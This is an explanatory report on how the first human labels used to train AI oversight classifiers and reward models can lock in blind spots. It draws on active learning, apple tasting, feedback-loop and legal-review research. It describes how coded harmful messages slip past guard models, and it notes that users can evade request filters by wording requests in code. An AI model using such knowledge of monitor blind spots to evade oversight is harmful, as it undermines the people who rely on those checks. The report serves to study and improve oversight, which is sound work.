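# How the first human labels shape the oversight classifiers and reward models trained on them

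## What are the first labels, and what would it mean for them to lock in a blind spot?

An oversight classifier is a model that flags harmful or forbidden inputs, outputs or actions of an AI system. A reward model scores an AI system's answers, and developers use those scores to train another model. Both learn from examples that people have judged: messages marked as harmful or harmless, or pairs of answers in which someone chose the one they preferred. The seed set is the first of these examples, labelled before any model helps choose what people look at.

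The seed set is usually a small part of the model's final training data, but its omissions may persist. If it leaves out some kind of harm, the model trained on it may miss that harm, and later labels may never include it because the same model influences what people label next.

### From judged examples to a working model

To build a classifier, developers collect items, ask people to mark each one, and run a training program that adjusts the model's parameters so its outputs match the marks as closely as possible. The target class is the kind of item the classifier should find, here harmful messages. For each new message, the finished classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, and the system flags the message if the number passes a threshold, often 0.5. Nobody has to write a rule for what counts as a threat. The model has only the marked examples, plus whatever it learned from general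 text if developers built it on a pretrained language model, as they now usually do.

Classifiers of this sort, called guard models, have become a common safety layer. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), they check a user's prompt, the assistant's answer or both against a written policy, and a company can update them without changing the assistant. Their training sets vary widely in size. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists 10,500 examples for the guard model ShieldGemma and 2.8 million for another, YuFeng-XGuard.

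The first examples don't have to come from real users. In the approach that *HaloGuard 1.0* follows, developers write a "constitution", a document that sets out permitted and restricted content, and a language model generates training examples from it. Human judgement then enters one step earlier, through the wording of the document. The generated examples can still have gaps. *BARRED* (2026), which presents a method for training custom classifiers from a policy and a few unlabelled examples, observes that synthetic datasets often fail to capture the full variety of a task.

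Reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give a real example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check a recent source, and the user preferred that answer. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. It uses only the difference between the two scores, so a single score means nothing by itself. The user in this example may have liked the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply, and it takes many varied comparisons to tell which.

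### Labelling in rounds

The main cost of labelling is people's time, so teams seldom label everything they have. In active learning, they label in rounds, and the current model helps choose the next items. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) describes the usual loop. A team trains a first model on the seed set and applies it to a large pool of unlabelled items. A selection rule picks a batch, people label it, and the team adds it to the training set and retrains the model. The loop stops when the model is good enough or the money runs out.

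Two rules for choosing which items to label go back at least to Lewis and Gale (1994), *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Uncertainty sampling picks the items that the current model classifies with the least certainty, in practice those with scores closest to 0.5. Relevance feedback picks the items with the highest scores. Lewis and Gale favoured uncertainty sampling, which on newswire headlines cut the labels needed for a given level of performance by as much as 500-fold. They warned that relevance feedback tends to select redundant examples and works less well as the classifier improves.

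Working systems combine the selection rules. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier by labelling a mixture of items picked at random, items with high scores and items with scores near 0.5. The paper compares this mixture with purely random selection. Both runs began with the same 6,000 public examples and added about 2,000 messages from real traffic in each of three rounds. About 40% of the messages picked by the mixture were undesired, against 3.4% of those picked at random, and the resulting classifier improved more in every category. This result from a real oversight classifier is a strong argument for letting the model choose what to label. But because both runs started with the same examples, it doesn't show what effect a different starting set would have had.

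Reward models can go through similar rounds. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), developers using the original method kept several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which those models disagreed most. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes another form of the loop, in which developers update the language model and then refine the reward model with fresh feedback.

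These rules all need a model that already works a little. The cold start is the stage when there are too few labels for the model's choices to be useful, so people have to find examples another way.

### Why teams seldom start from a random sample

A random sample would be the obvious way to begin, since it favours no kind of harm over another, but it contains few examples of the target class when prevalence, the share of all items that belong to that class, is low. Silcock and Löwe (2026) point out in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that at 1% prevalence, 1,000 random labels yield about ten examples. Lewis and Gale noted that at 0.1% prevalence, 500 random labels will usually contain none.

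Real harms can be rarer still. In a sample of user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. At 0.017%, a team would have to read nearly 6,000 prompts to expect one example and nearly 300,000 to expect fifty. Later figures for ChatGPT are of the same order. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* calls conversations that raise concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". The company estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, as quoted by Cyber Daily.

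So teams search for examples of the rare class instead of relying on random samples. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) uses the case of a hate-speech filter, where a simple web search turns up plenty of hateful text while a random batch probably contains none. The paper also gives a toy problem that shows how much one found example helps. Suppose the target class is a short stretch of a line, and the learner can only ask whether a given point lies inside it. Locating the stretch to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of a thousand questions, nearly all of them asked before the learner hits a point inside. If someone supplies one such point, the learner can find each end by repeated halving, in roughly ten questions.

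OpenAI's team did something comparable for self-harm. Public datasets were hard to find, so they wrote templates, had GPT-3 generate texts from them, and labelled the results.

Searching finds only the kinds of examples people think to search for. Silcock and Löwe give the example of news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to serve as a keyword and "birth control" looks precise, but coverage that uses the second phrase leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives, which someone choosing keywords would be unlikely to guess. They conclude that random sampling is the only unbiased way to start, but that rarity rules it out. The claim about rarity is a little strong for a rich company at 1% prevalence, where 10,000 random labels would yield about a hundred examples, but it is hard to dispute at 0.017%.

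Lawyers have the same difficulty when they use trained models to find documents for a lawsuit. They call prevalence "richness", and they have long argued over whether to start from a keyword search or a random sample. Cormack and Grossman's *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* examined eight such tasks, in which prevalence ranged from 0.25% to 3.92%. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) treats content moderation as the same type of problem, in which reviewers must find a very high share of a class. The legal terms don't all transfer directly, though. In *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* (2013), Grossman and Cormack complained that lawyers use "seed set" for different things, with some meaning the entire final training set.

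### How a good score can hide a gap

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. Of the harmful messages, 900 are open threats and 100 are coded threats, which are just as menacing but use words that look innocent to an outsider. Each is a subgroup, a distinct kind of item within the target class. A team builds its seed set by searching for violent words, so the set contains open threats but no coded ones. Suppose the classifier trained on this set flags 900 messages, of which 810 are open threats, 90 are harmless and none are coded threats.

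Three standard measures summarise the classifier's performance. Recall is the share of the target class that it finds, here 810 of 1,000, or 81%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, here 810 of 900, or 90%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), here about 0.85. We can compare this classifier with a second one that catches the same number of harmful messages but spreads its misses evenly.

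| | Trained on open threats only | Misses spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Open threats found | 810 of 900 (90%) | 729 of 900 (81%) |
| Coded threats found | 0 of 100 (0%) | 81 of 100 (81%) |
| Recall | 81% | 81% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two classifiers look equally good in the last three rows, but the first misses every threat written in code. These coded threats are a blind spot, a subgroup that the model misses much more often than the rest of the target class. F1 hides the blind spot because, as Silcock and Löwe observe, it weights each subgroup by its size. The problem is even harder to detect if the team collected its test messages with the same keyword search, because the test then contains no coded threats. Measured recall rises to 90% and F1 to 0.90.

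### Three routes from the first labels to the later ones

The simplest cause of a blind spot is missing examples. If the seed set contains no coded threats, the first model can recognise them only if its general knowledge of language happens to help.

A seed set may also cover a subgroup and judge it wrongly. If the set includes ten coded threats and the first labellers, who don't know the code, mark all ten as harmless, the model learns to let such messages through, and every further label made by the same standard confirms the mistake. People can also pass on such a mistake without a model. Markov and colleagues report that imprecise instructions made annotators fall back on their subjective judgement. In response, they held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and on disagreements between outside annotators and internal auditors, and added what they learned to the instructions as definitions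 and examples. They also needed initial data to train the annotators as well as the first model. Both practices make labels more consistent, but they can also pass an early ruling, right or wrong, to people who weren't there when it was made.

Finally, the first labels can lock in a blind spot through selection, because they affect what people label next. A model trained on open threats may give a coded threat a score near 0. Relevance feedback picks the messages with the highest scores for people to label, and uncertainty sampling picks those with scores near the middle, so neither shows the coded threat to a person.

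The routes are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Labelling a random batch of messages will eventually turn up coded threats that the model would not have selected, but it won't help a labeller who cannot read the code. The same routes apply to reward models: which prompts and answers the first comparisons cover, what the first judges preferred, and which pairs people see afterwards.

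### When a gap becomes lock-in

Every small sample leaves something out. In the example, even a perfectly random set of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no coded threat. Further random labels close this initial gap. After 5,000, the chance is below 1%, although a handful of examples may still be too few for the model to learn from. A blind spot is locked in only if it persists after many further labels, and it can do damage without being permanent. A badly trained model can be trained again, but Margatina and Aletras write that "there is no going back" once a team has spent its labelling budget.

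A blind spot in a finished model is not enough to show lock-in. Coded threats might be hard to recognise, in which case a model that started with plenty of them would miss them too. Or the labelling budget might have been too small for any method to find them. A fair test therefore needs one comparison run whose first labels include the missed subgroup, and another that labels the same number of examples, chosen at random.

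Silcock and Löwe came close to this design. They started from 100 labelled documents, with all the target-class examples drawn from one subgroup, and added 1,000 labels over ten rounds. On news articles, where the starting labels left out sports, uncertainty sampling closed the gap, and the resulting classifier found 90% of the sports articles in the test set. On social media comments, where the only hate speech in the starting labels was against Muslims, uncertainty sampling produced a classifier that found 2% of the hate speech against other religious groups, compared with 17% for random labelling. That looks like lock-in, but uncertainty sampling found only 5% of the target class even when the starting labels covered all the religious groups, so the one-sided start cannot fully explain the poor result. The classifier was also a small language model trained on 1,100 labels, which is very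 different from a deployed safety system.

Other evidence on whether the seed set matters is mixed. Margatina and Aletras cite a 2019 study by Prabhu and colleagues that found no effect from different seed sets across the methods it compared. They also explain that such results may not carry over to practice, because researchers usually start with a labelled dataset and draw the seed set at random within each class. A team facing unlabelled traffic cannot do this. A seed set drawn this way will tend to include the larger subgroups in proportion, while one from a keyword search can miss a subgroup altogether.

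## How can a gap in the first labels survive thousands of further labels?

A gap in the seed set survives when the first model gives the missing subgroup scores that are wrong and extreme. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example, trained only on open threats, receives a coded one, a friendly note that mentions which school the recipient's children attend. The note resembles thousands of ordinary messages about schools, so it gets a score of perhaps 0.02. The score alone doesn't show whether the training set held many similar messages, all harmless, or held none, leaving the classifier to rely on a superficial likeness.

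Uncertainty sampling doesn't select a note with a score that low, so people label song lyrics, jokes, talk about video games and the less obvious open threats instead. The team retrains the model, which now separates open threats from rap lyrics more reliably. But the training set still has no coded threats, so the note still scores about 0.02, or less if the batch included some harmless notes about schools. The team then uses this second model to choose the next batch. Silcock and Löwe describe the same chain, in which later classifiers inherit the bias of the first. They add that a team can't correct the bias directly, because it would need to know which part of the target class was missing, and if it knew that, it could search for the missing part.

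Labelling more messages may not help. Suppose 3,000 of the 100,000 messages score between 0.3 and 0.7, and none of them is a coded threat. The team could label 100 messages a round from that range for 20 rounds and never find a coded threat. If it had picked 2,000 messages at random from the full 100,000, it would have labelled two coded threats on average. Even those few might lead similar messages to score higher in the next round.

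### A learner that never reaches the better threshold

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) uses points on a line to show that the error can be permanent. The points lie in four groups, and the classifier labels everything to the right of a single cut-off positive and everything to the left negative. No cut-off gets every point right, but some make fewer errors than others.

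| Group, from left to right | Share of points | True label | Cut-off inside the third group | Cut-off just left of the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | Negative | Correct | Correct |
| Second | 5% | Positive | All wrong | Correct |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive | Correct | Left half wrong |
| Fourth | 45% | Positive | Correct | Correct |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

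The algorithm starts with a few random points. Ten such points have a 60% chance of including none from the second group. If they include none, the algorithm has only narrowed the boundary to somewhere between the two large outer groups. It puts its cut-off in the middle of that gap, where the third group sits, and asks for the label of the nearest point, which is also in the third group. The answer shifts the cut-off slightly, and the next query lands in the third group again. "So will every subsequent query point, forever," Dasgupta and Hsu write. Even with infinitely many labels, the cut-off settles at 5% error, twice the best achievable. Random labelling would take one label in twenty from the second group and end up at the better cut-off.

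If the positive points are the target class, the inferior classifier finds 90% of them and raises no false alarms, but it misses every positive point in the second group. A single seed label from that group could have changed the outcome, because the first cut-off would then have been to the group's left and the queries would have concentrated there instead.

The trap depends on how the algorithm measures uncertainty. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta points out that many cut-offs fit the first labels equally well. Some lie to the left of the second group and some to the right, so they classify it differently. An algorithm that keeps all of these cut-offs as candidates, and requests a label for any point they classify differently, will not overlook the group. The loop breaks if the algorithm measures uncertainty by disagreement among all the models that fit the labels, rather than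 by closeness to the current model's boundary. Such algorithms have their own drawbacks, which a later section covers.

Where the missing group lies also matters. Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017), in *Interpretable Active Learning*, put four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with the two lower clusters in one class and the two upper ones in the other. They drew the first 50 labels only from the lower left and upper right clusters. A straight boundary between those two clusters runs diagonally across the square, through both omitted clusters. The omitted points therefore got scores near 0.5, so uncertainty sampling picked them, and over 50 runs their excess uncertainty fell as expected.

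A subgroup left out of the seed set becomes a lasting blind spot only if it also falls well inside the wrong side of the first boundary. Coded threats are likely to fall there, because the people who write them choose words that look harmless.

### Missed clusters and missed classes

Researchers had found the effect in real text before Dasgupta and Hsu illustrated it with points on a line. In *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) studied how to decide whether a classifier trained by active learning is good enough to deploy. They concluded that the bias in a training set built this way makes it hard to tell whether the model has learned a class at all, and gave evidence that no general and efficient method removes the difficulty.

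The same three researchers called the cause the missed cluster effect in a short follow-up, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007). Uncertainty sampling quickly focuses on the boundary of an early classifier. This works well if the relevant documents form one cluster, but it can miss whole clusters if they form several. After 100 rounds of uncertainty sampling on a Reuters news archive, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters. In one category, GVIO, recall was 54% after 200 rounds, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on every available label.

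That comparison is weaker than it looks because the actively trained classifier had seen only 66 relevant documents and the other had seen far more. Some of the shortfall may reflect the small number of labels rather than how the algorithm chose them. A check partway through the run, after 50 rounds, gives stronger evidence. The researchers searched the unlabelled documents for words characteristic of the labelled ones. Relevant documents were about 15 times as common in the results as in the whole pool, and the classifier had rejected most of them. The pool therefore contained many documents that could have corrected the classifier, but they were on the side of the boundary from which uncertainty sampling seldom selects documents.

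A missed cluster is hard to study because nobody has a list of the clusters. In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009) therefore tested a special case, the missed class effect, in which the model overlooks an entire labelled class. Their task was named entity recognition, where a model marks the words in a text that name things such as people, genes and diseases. They mixed newswire and biomedical sentences so that words naming cancers were about nine times as common as words naming people, and no sentence contained both. Some runs started from 20 sentences that contained neither.

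The model soon learned to recognize the cancers. It failed to recognize the people's names until it had labels for more than 4,000 words if it selected single words for labeling, or almost 30,000 if it selected whole sentences. Until then, it confidently mislabeled the names. Tomanek and colleagues note that if the team had stopped labeling before that point, the model would have done reasonably well on the common class and learned nothing about the rare one.

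Unlike the learner on the line, this model recovered. It occasionally mistook a person's name for a doubtful case of a cancer and selected it for labeling "by accident". The correct label lowered the model's confidence about similar words, so uncertainty sampling picked more of them, and performance on the rare class rose steeply. Such accidents are more frequent when the missing class is common or resembles a class the model already has. They are very unlikely when the class is extremely rare, as serious harms usually are.

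The experiment also compared active learning with random selection, which is necessary to support a claim of lock-in. When the algorithm chose whole sentences from the mixed corpus, random selection beat active learning on average over ten runs with every kind of seed set except the one rich in people's names. When it chose single words, active learning beat random selection with every kind of seed set, but random selection is a very weak baseline there because so few words are names of either kind. Even with single words, a seed set that covered the rare class well did significantly better than the others.

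In ordinary biomedical text, by contrast, choosing whole sentences to label nearly removed the problem. About a quarter of the sentences containing the common class also contained the rare one, so people labelled the rare class as a by-product. A safety team might get a similar benefit from labelling whole conversations instead of single messages, if people who send coded threats also send open ones. This is an inference from a different task, and labelling whole conversations would not help with people who send only coded threats.

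Attenberg and Provost's *Inactive Learning?* (2011) is closer to a safety team's problem. According to Silcock and Löwe, it reports missed clusters inside a rare target class and warns that overall scores hide them.

A starting set can have a lasting effect even when it omits nothing obvious. Phillips and colleagues also used records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to train models that predict rearrest. They drew 150 random starting sets of 400 people and added 1,500 labels to each by uncertainty sampling. For each racial group, they measured how often the model was uncertain about its members compared with everyone else. Groups with more excess uncertainty at the start tended to have more at the end, and the paper calls the effect of the starting set strong and long-lasting.

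The link is more modest than that, since the initial value accounted for between 12% and 26% of the variation in the final one within each group. Some link is also expected because the first 400 labels still made up a fifth of the final 1,900. Uncertainty also differs from a blind spot, which consists of confident errors that uncertainty sampling fails to reach.

None of these experiments used an oversight classifier or a reward model, and all of them used much simpler models than a safety team would now choose. A pretrained language model may already represent coded threats similarly to open ones. A later section covers tests of this.

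### Relevance feedback and the end of the open threats

Relevance feedback is at first even narrower than uncertainty sampling. In the running example, it sends people open threats, and each one they confirm helps the model find more. But a fixed pool has only 900 open threats. Once people have labelled those, the rule still picks the highest-scoring messages that remain, even if the model scores them as harmless. Of the 99,100 messages still unlabelled, 100 are coded threats, and how soon people see one depends on how high the coded threats rank.

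| Position of the coded threats in the remaining list | Average number of messages read to reach the first one |
|---|---|
| Spread through the top tenth | About 100 |
| Spread through the whole list | About 1,000 |
| Spread through the bottom half | About 50,000 |

In the first case, the model has some useful signal. For instance, coded threats, like open ones, may mention a named person and a place more often than other messages do. Relevance feedback can use a difference as small as 0.02 versus 0.01, whereas uncertainty sampling treats both messages as settled. In the second case, relevance feedback does no better than random sampling. In the third, the model has learned to treat friendliness as a sign of harmlessness, so it puts the coded threats at the back of the queue. The table holds the ranking fixed, but in practice each retraining would change it. When people do find a coded threat,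 the model can raise the scores of others like it, though they may have to find a second code with different words separately.

So the loop in relevance feedback breaks if the known subgroup (the open threats) runs out, the missing subgroup outranks most harmless messages, and people keep reading long enough to reach it. They may well stop too soon. In continuous active learning, the form of legal review in which people read the top-scored documents, they stop when few relevant documents turn up, and few will turn up just after the open threats run out.

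In live traffic, the open threats never run out. At the rates in the example, a service that handles a million messages a day would receive 9,000 open threats a day. A team that labels only the top 2,000 messages each day would never reach the messages ranked below those threats.

### When people review only what the classifier flags

After deployment, the classifier's own flags may determine which messages get labeled, with no pool or deliberate selection rule. Reviewers check the flagged messages, and their verdicts become training labels. In the running example, reviewers see 900 flagged messages and find that 90 are harmless. The next model can learn from those 90 false alarms, but it gets no corrections for the 190 threats that the first model missed, because nobody looked at them. If the team also treats every unflagged message as harmless for training, all 100 coded threats enter the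 training set with the wrong label.

Theorists call this the apple tasting problem, after *Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000). Someone must either taste each apple or throw it away, and can learn whether it was rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting: Combinatorial Dimensions and Minimax Rates* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of spam filtering, where users notice spam in their inbox but often don't check the mail that the filter removed. Flag-only review has the same structure in reverse, since people check only the items that the classifier flags.

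When reviewers see only flagged messages, they can correct false alarms but not misses. Two examples from Raman and colleagues, adapted here to messages, show the difference. Suppose that exactly one message in an endless list of possible messages is harmful, and that it may arrive many times. A classifier that passes everything until corrected would make only one mistake if it always learned the true label afterwards. With flag-only review, it passes the harmful message every time because it is never corrected. Now suppose instead that exactly one message is harmless, and the classifier starts by flagging everything. Reviewers correct it the first time that message arrives, and it makes no further mistakes.

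The solution is to review some messages that the classifier would have passed. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert an ordinary learning algorithm into one that does this, and they bounded the number of mistakes it makes. If the ordinary algorithm makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses when given the correct label after every message, then after T messages with one-sided feedback, the converted algorithm makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average.

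A rough calculation explains the square root. Suppose a team reviews a random fraction p of the messages that its classifier passes. It makes up to pT needless checks, which count as false alarms. Each of the M₋ misses from which the algorithm would have learned at once now happens about 1/p times before a check catches it, for a total of about M₋/p misses. The sum of pT and M₋/p is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋).

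With M₊ and M₋ both equal to 10, full feedback allows at most 20 mistakes, however many messages arrive. With one-sided feedback, the limit is 2,010 mistakes over 100,000 messages and about 6,300 over a million. The limit keeps growing, but it falls from about 2% of messages to 0.6%, so the algorithm does learn. Raman and colleagues proved that growth with the square root of the number of messages is unavoidable for some problems that can be learned with a fixed number of mistakes under full feedback. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2025) adds that the extra checks need not be random, since a fixed procedure can also learn with a similar limit on its mistakes.

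These guarantees assume that some rule available to the model labels every message correctly, and they cover the worst possible order of arrival. They show that checking passed messages can work, but finding enough examples may take a long time when harms are rare. In the running example, checking 1% of the unflagged messages adds about 990 reviews per 100,000 messages and finds one coded threat on average. Finding ten would take a million messages. Some developers do label material outside the flagged set. OpenAI's moderation team, for instance, included randomly chosen messages in its mixture. It is unclear how many oversight classifiers learn only from what they flag.

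Reward models may have a one-sided loop too, though this is an inference from how they work. Developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so any kind of answer it wrongly scores low becomes rarer. If people then compare only answers from the newly trained language model, they seldom see the kind that would reveal the error.

### Why the review record is a poor test

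One-sided feedback also makes evaluations of a replacement model less accurate. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants.

Suppose the safety team builds a better classifier that flags the same 810 open threats, plus 60 coded threats and 120 harmless messages. Its true precision is 88% and its recall is 87%, compared with 90% and 81% for the old classifier. But the team has no recorded verdict on the 60 coded threats. If the team counts messages without a verdict as harmless, the new classifier's precision appears to be only 82% and its recall looks no better than before, so the team might well keep the old one.

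Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of item it under-represents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such standard adjustments often can't handle selective labels effectively, even when the records include every fact that influenced the decisions. If reviewers check one coded threat in a hundred, the team can count each checked threat a hundred times, but in the extreme case where they check none, the team has no labels to reweight.

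### An urn model of the loop

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and colleagues, 2017) analyses what happens when such a record also determines where people look next. Predictive policing software sends patrols to districts with more recorded crime, the patrols record the crime they find there, and the new records guide later patrols. The paper models this with an urn that holds one red ball for each recorded crime in district A and one blue ball for each in district B. Every day the police draw a ball at random, send a patrol to that district and put the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

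Suppose patrols are equally likely to find a crime in either district, but the urn starts with nine red balls and one blue. Red is at first nine times as likely to be drawn, so the police are nine times as likely to add a red ball, and the expected share of red stays at 90% however long the process runs. The share in any single run drifts up or down before it settles, but the chance that blue ends up with at least half the balls is only 1 in 512, even though half is its correct share. A lopsided start can persist through any number of later records, even when every record is accurate. If the urn starts with no blue balls, which is the equivalent of the coded threats' position, no patrol ever goes to district B.

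The result changes if the districts differ. Suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 9% of visits to B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send about 53% to A and 47% to B. In the urn, A's share approaches 100%, even if B began with most of the balls. The small difference in how often patrols find crime determines this outcome, and the starting record affects only how long it takes. A review team that sends its effort wherever it last found the most harm could therefore abandon a subgroup that its seed set covered well.

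The loop breaks if each recorded crime is weighted in inverse proportion to the chance of looking where it was found. If patrols go to A nine times as often as to B, a crime found in A should add a ninth as much to the record as one found in B. On average, the additions then match the true crime rates, and in time the patrols do too. Ensign and colleagues propose remedies of this type, which change the data fed to the policing software but not the software itself. These remedies also require that every area have some chance of being patrolled.

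Reports from outside the loop also help, since they arrive whether or not a patrol is present, but they may not be enough. Suppose crime is twice as common in A as in B, and residents' reports add half as many incidents in each district as a full-time patrol would find. A's share of patrols then settles at about 78%, below the 100% it would reach without the reports but still above the correct two-thirds.

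When a classifier screens messages between people, the recipients can supply such reports, and someone who receives a coded threat has good reason to report it. A classifier that screens requests to an AI system often has no one with a reason to report its misses, since a user who gets forbidden help by wording a request in code is unlikely to say that the filter missed it.

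## Does the choice of first documents matter in legal review?

Legal review offers some of the most direct tests of whether later labels correct a poor start. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents the other side requests, and a company may have to find a few thousand of them among a million emails. Technology-assisted review (TAR) uses a trained model to find them. Since 2013, lawyers and researchers have argued over whether a bad choice of first documents does lasting harm.

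How much the seed set matters depends largely on what people do after labelling it. *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) describes three protocols. In simple passive learning, people pick all the training documents or draw them at random. In simple active learning, the model picks most of them, usually by uncertainty sampling. Both protocols produce a finished model that people then apply to the rest of the collection, and the industry groups them as TAR 1.0. In continuous active learning, or TAR 2.0, people keep reading the top-scored documents and regularly retraining the model until few relevant documents turn up, so there is no finished model to apply afterwards. Grossman and Cormack developed continuous active learning and advocate it, so results from other teams are especially useful.

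### The case against a hand-picked seed set

Rule 26(g) of the US federal court rules requires lawyers who hand over documents to certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry. Courts must sanction lawyers who break this rule without substantial justification. *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (Schieneman and Gricks, 2013) considers what this duty means for a lawyer who trains a model to extend a few people's judgements to the whole collection. If the lawyer picks the "most interesting" documents as the seed set, the model may learn only what those documents have in common.

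Schieneman and Gricks illustrated the danger of a narrow seed set with a support vector machine, a model that treats each document as a point in space. It finds a boundary between the relevant and irrelevant training documents, then classifies every other document by the side on which it falls. Suppose a lawyer in a price-fixing case builds the seed set only from emails that contain the word "price". If managers arranged the scheme through vague lunch invitations, the model would probably classify those emails as irrelevant. They argued that a lawyer who "knowingly, or even blindly" imposes such a limit fails to make a reasonable effort. They didn't demand perfection, but they wanted the seed set to reflect the full breadth of relevant material.

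This is a sound account of a model trained once, but it leaves open whether the lunch invitations would still be missing after people had read several thousand more documents that the model selected.

### The reply and the eight-matter experiment

In 2014, Cormack and Grossman accepted that this bias might occur in passive learning, but found it "more difficult to imagine how such a bias could persist" through continuous active learning. They also argued that a random sample can itself create a blind spot. Their example is a collection of a million emails, of which 10,000 are relevant, and 100,000 spreadsheets, of which 1,000 are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, of which "as likely as not, none would be relevant". A model trained on that set might learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant.

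The chance that the sample contains no relevant spreadsheet is about 37%, the same as the chance that a random set of 1,000 messages contains none of the coded threats. Cormack and Grossman argued that non-random selection can fill such a gap by finding rare types of document, but a keyword search will find them only if the searcher thinks to look for them.

To test the protocols, Cormack and Grossman simulated eight reviews. Four used 723,537 documents from the failed energy company Enron and came from a 2009 evaluation at TREC, a series of search-technology trials that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. The other four came from real legal matters. Each simulation started with 1,000 documents and added 1,000 more per round, using recorded relevance judgments in place of a live reviewer. The researchers counted how many documents people would have to read, during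 training and review combined, to find 75% of the relevant ones. According to Schieneman and Gricks, a court had accepted that level of recall in 2012.

The table gives results in thousands of documents. The effort shown for simple active and simple passive learning assumes the best training-set size, which a real team could not know in advance.

| Matter | Prevalence | Continuous, keyword seed set | Continuous, random seed set | Simple active, keyword seed set | Simple passive, all random |
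|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 637 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 15 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 19 | 18 | 37 |

In seven of the eight matters, choosing a keyword seed set over a random one changed the number of documents people had to read with continuous active learning by no more than 4,000. How people chose the later documents usually mattered far more. Passive learning required reading about two to sixteen times as many documents as continuous active learning from a keyword seed set.

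The model also found relevant documents that the seed search had missed. In Matter 207, the request concerned fantasy football and gambling on football, and the seed documents came from a search for "football" or the name "Eric Bass". That search matched only 49% of the relevant documents, so to reach 75% recall, the model had to find at least another 26% that contained neither term. In Matter C, the seed search matched 26% of the relevant documents, so the model had to find at least another 49% to reach the same recall.

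This is good evidence against a complete lock-in, but a review can reach 75% recall and still miss an entire subgroup that makes up a quarter or less of the target class. The 2014 study didn't measure subgroups separately, so its remark about bias was a conjecture.

### Matter 203 and the single-document start

The only severe failure in the table was Matter 203, where the random seed set contained two relevant documents. This was a typical draw, since a sample of 1,000 at 0.25% prevalence contains two or three on average, but the effort rose from 6,000 documents to 637,000. Reading the collection in random order would have taken less effort, about 543,000 documents. Simple active learning did almost as badly from a random seed set, needing 614,000.

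The failure seems to have had more to do with the learning algorithm than with those two documents. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, suspected that their original model couldn't generalise well from so few relevant examples. They redesigned the process to start from a single relevant document. In each round, the program adds 100 random documents to the training set, temporarily labels them irrelevant, trains the model, and then removes them. People first read one document, then batches that are each about 10% bigger than the last. The new version also uses whole words, weighted by how distinctive they are, instead of four-character fragments.

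The experiments compared three types of first document: a relevant one picked at random, the top relevant search result, and an artificial document made from the text of the legal request. On Matter 203, reaching 75% recall took 4,300 documents with the random start, 3,800 with the search result and 4,100 with the artificial document. On the other three Enron matters, the best and worst starts differed by no more than 300 documents. These figures exclude the work of finding the first document, which would take about 400 documents on Matter 203 if they were read at random. In further experiments, chance differences between runs were much larger than any consistent difference between types of first document.

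Cormack and Grossman conjectured that the changing set of random documents also helps the model cover different aspects of a topic. A new set of negative examples may shift the model's boundary enough to bring up a different kind of document, much as a random step can free a search program stuck at a local optimum. Their only evidence was a side experiment in which 1,000 random documents appeared to work worse than 100. That result could have had another cause, such as too many negative examples for each positive one.

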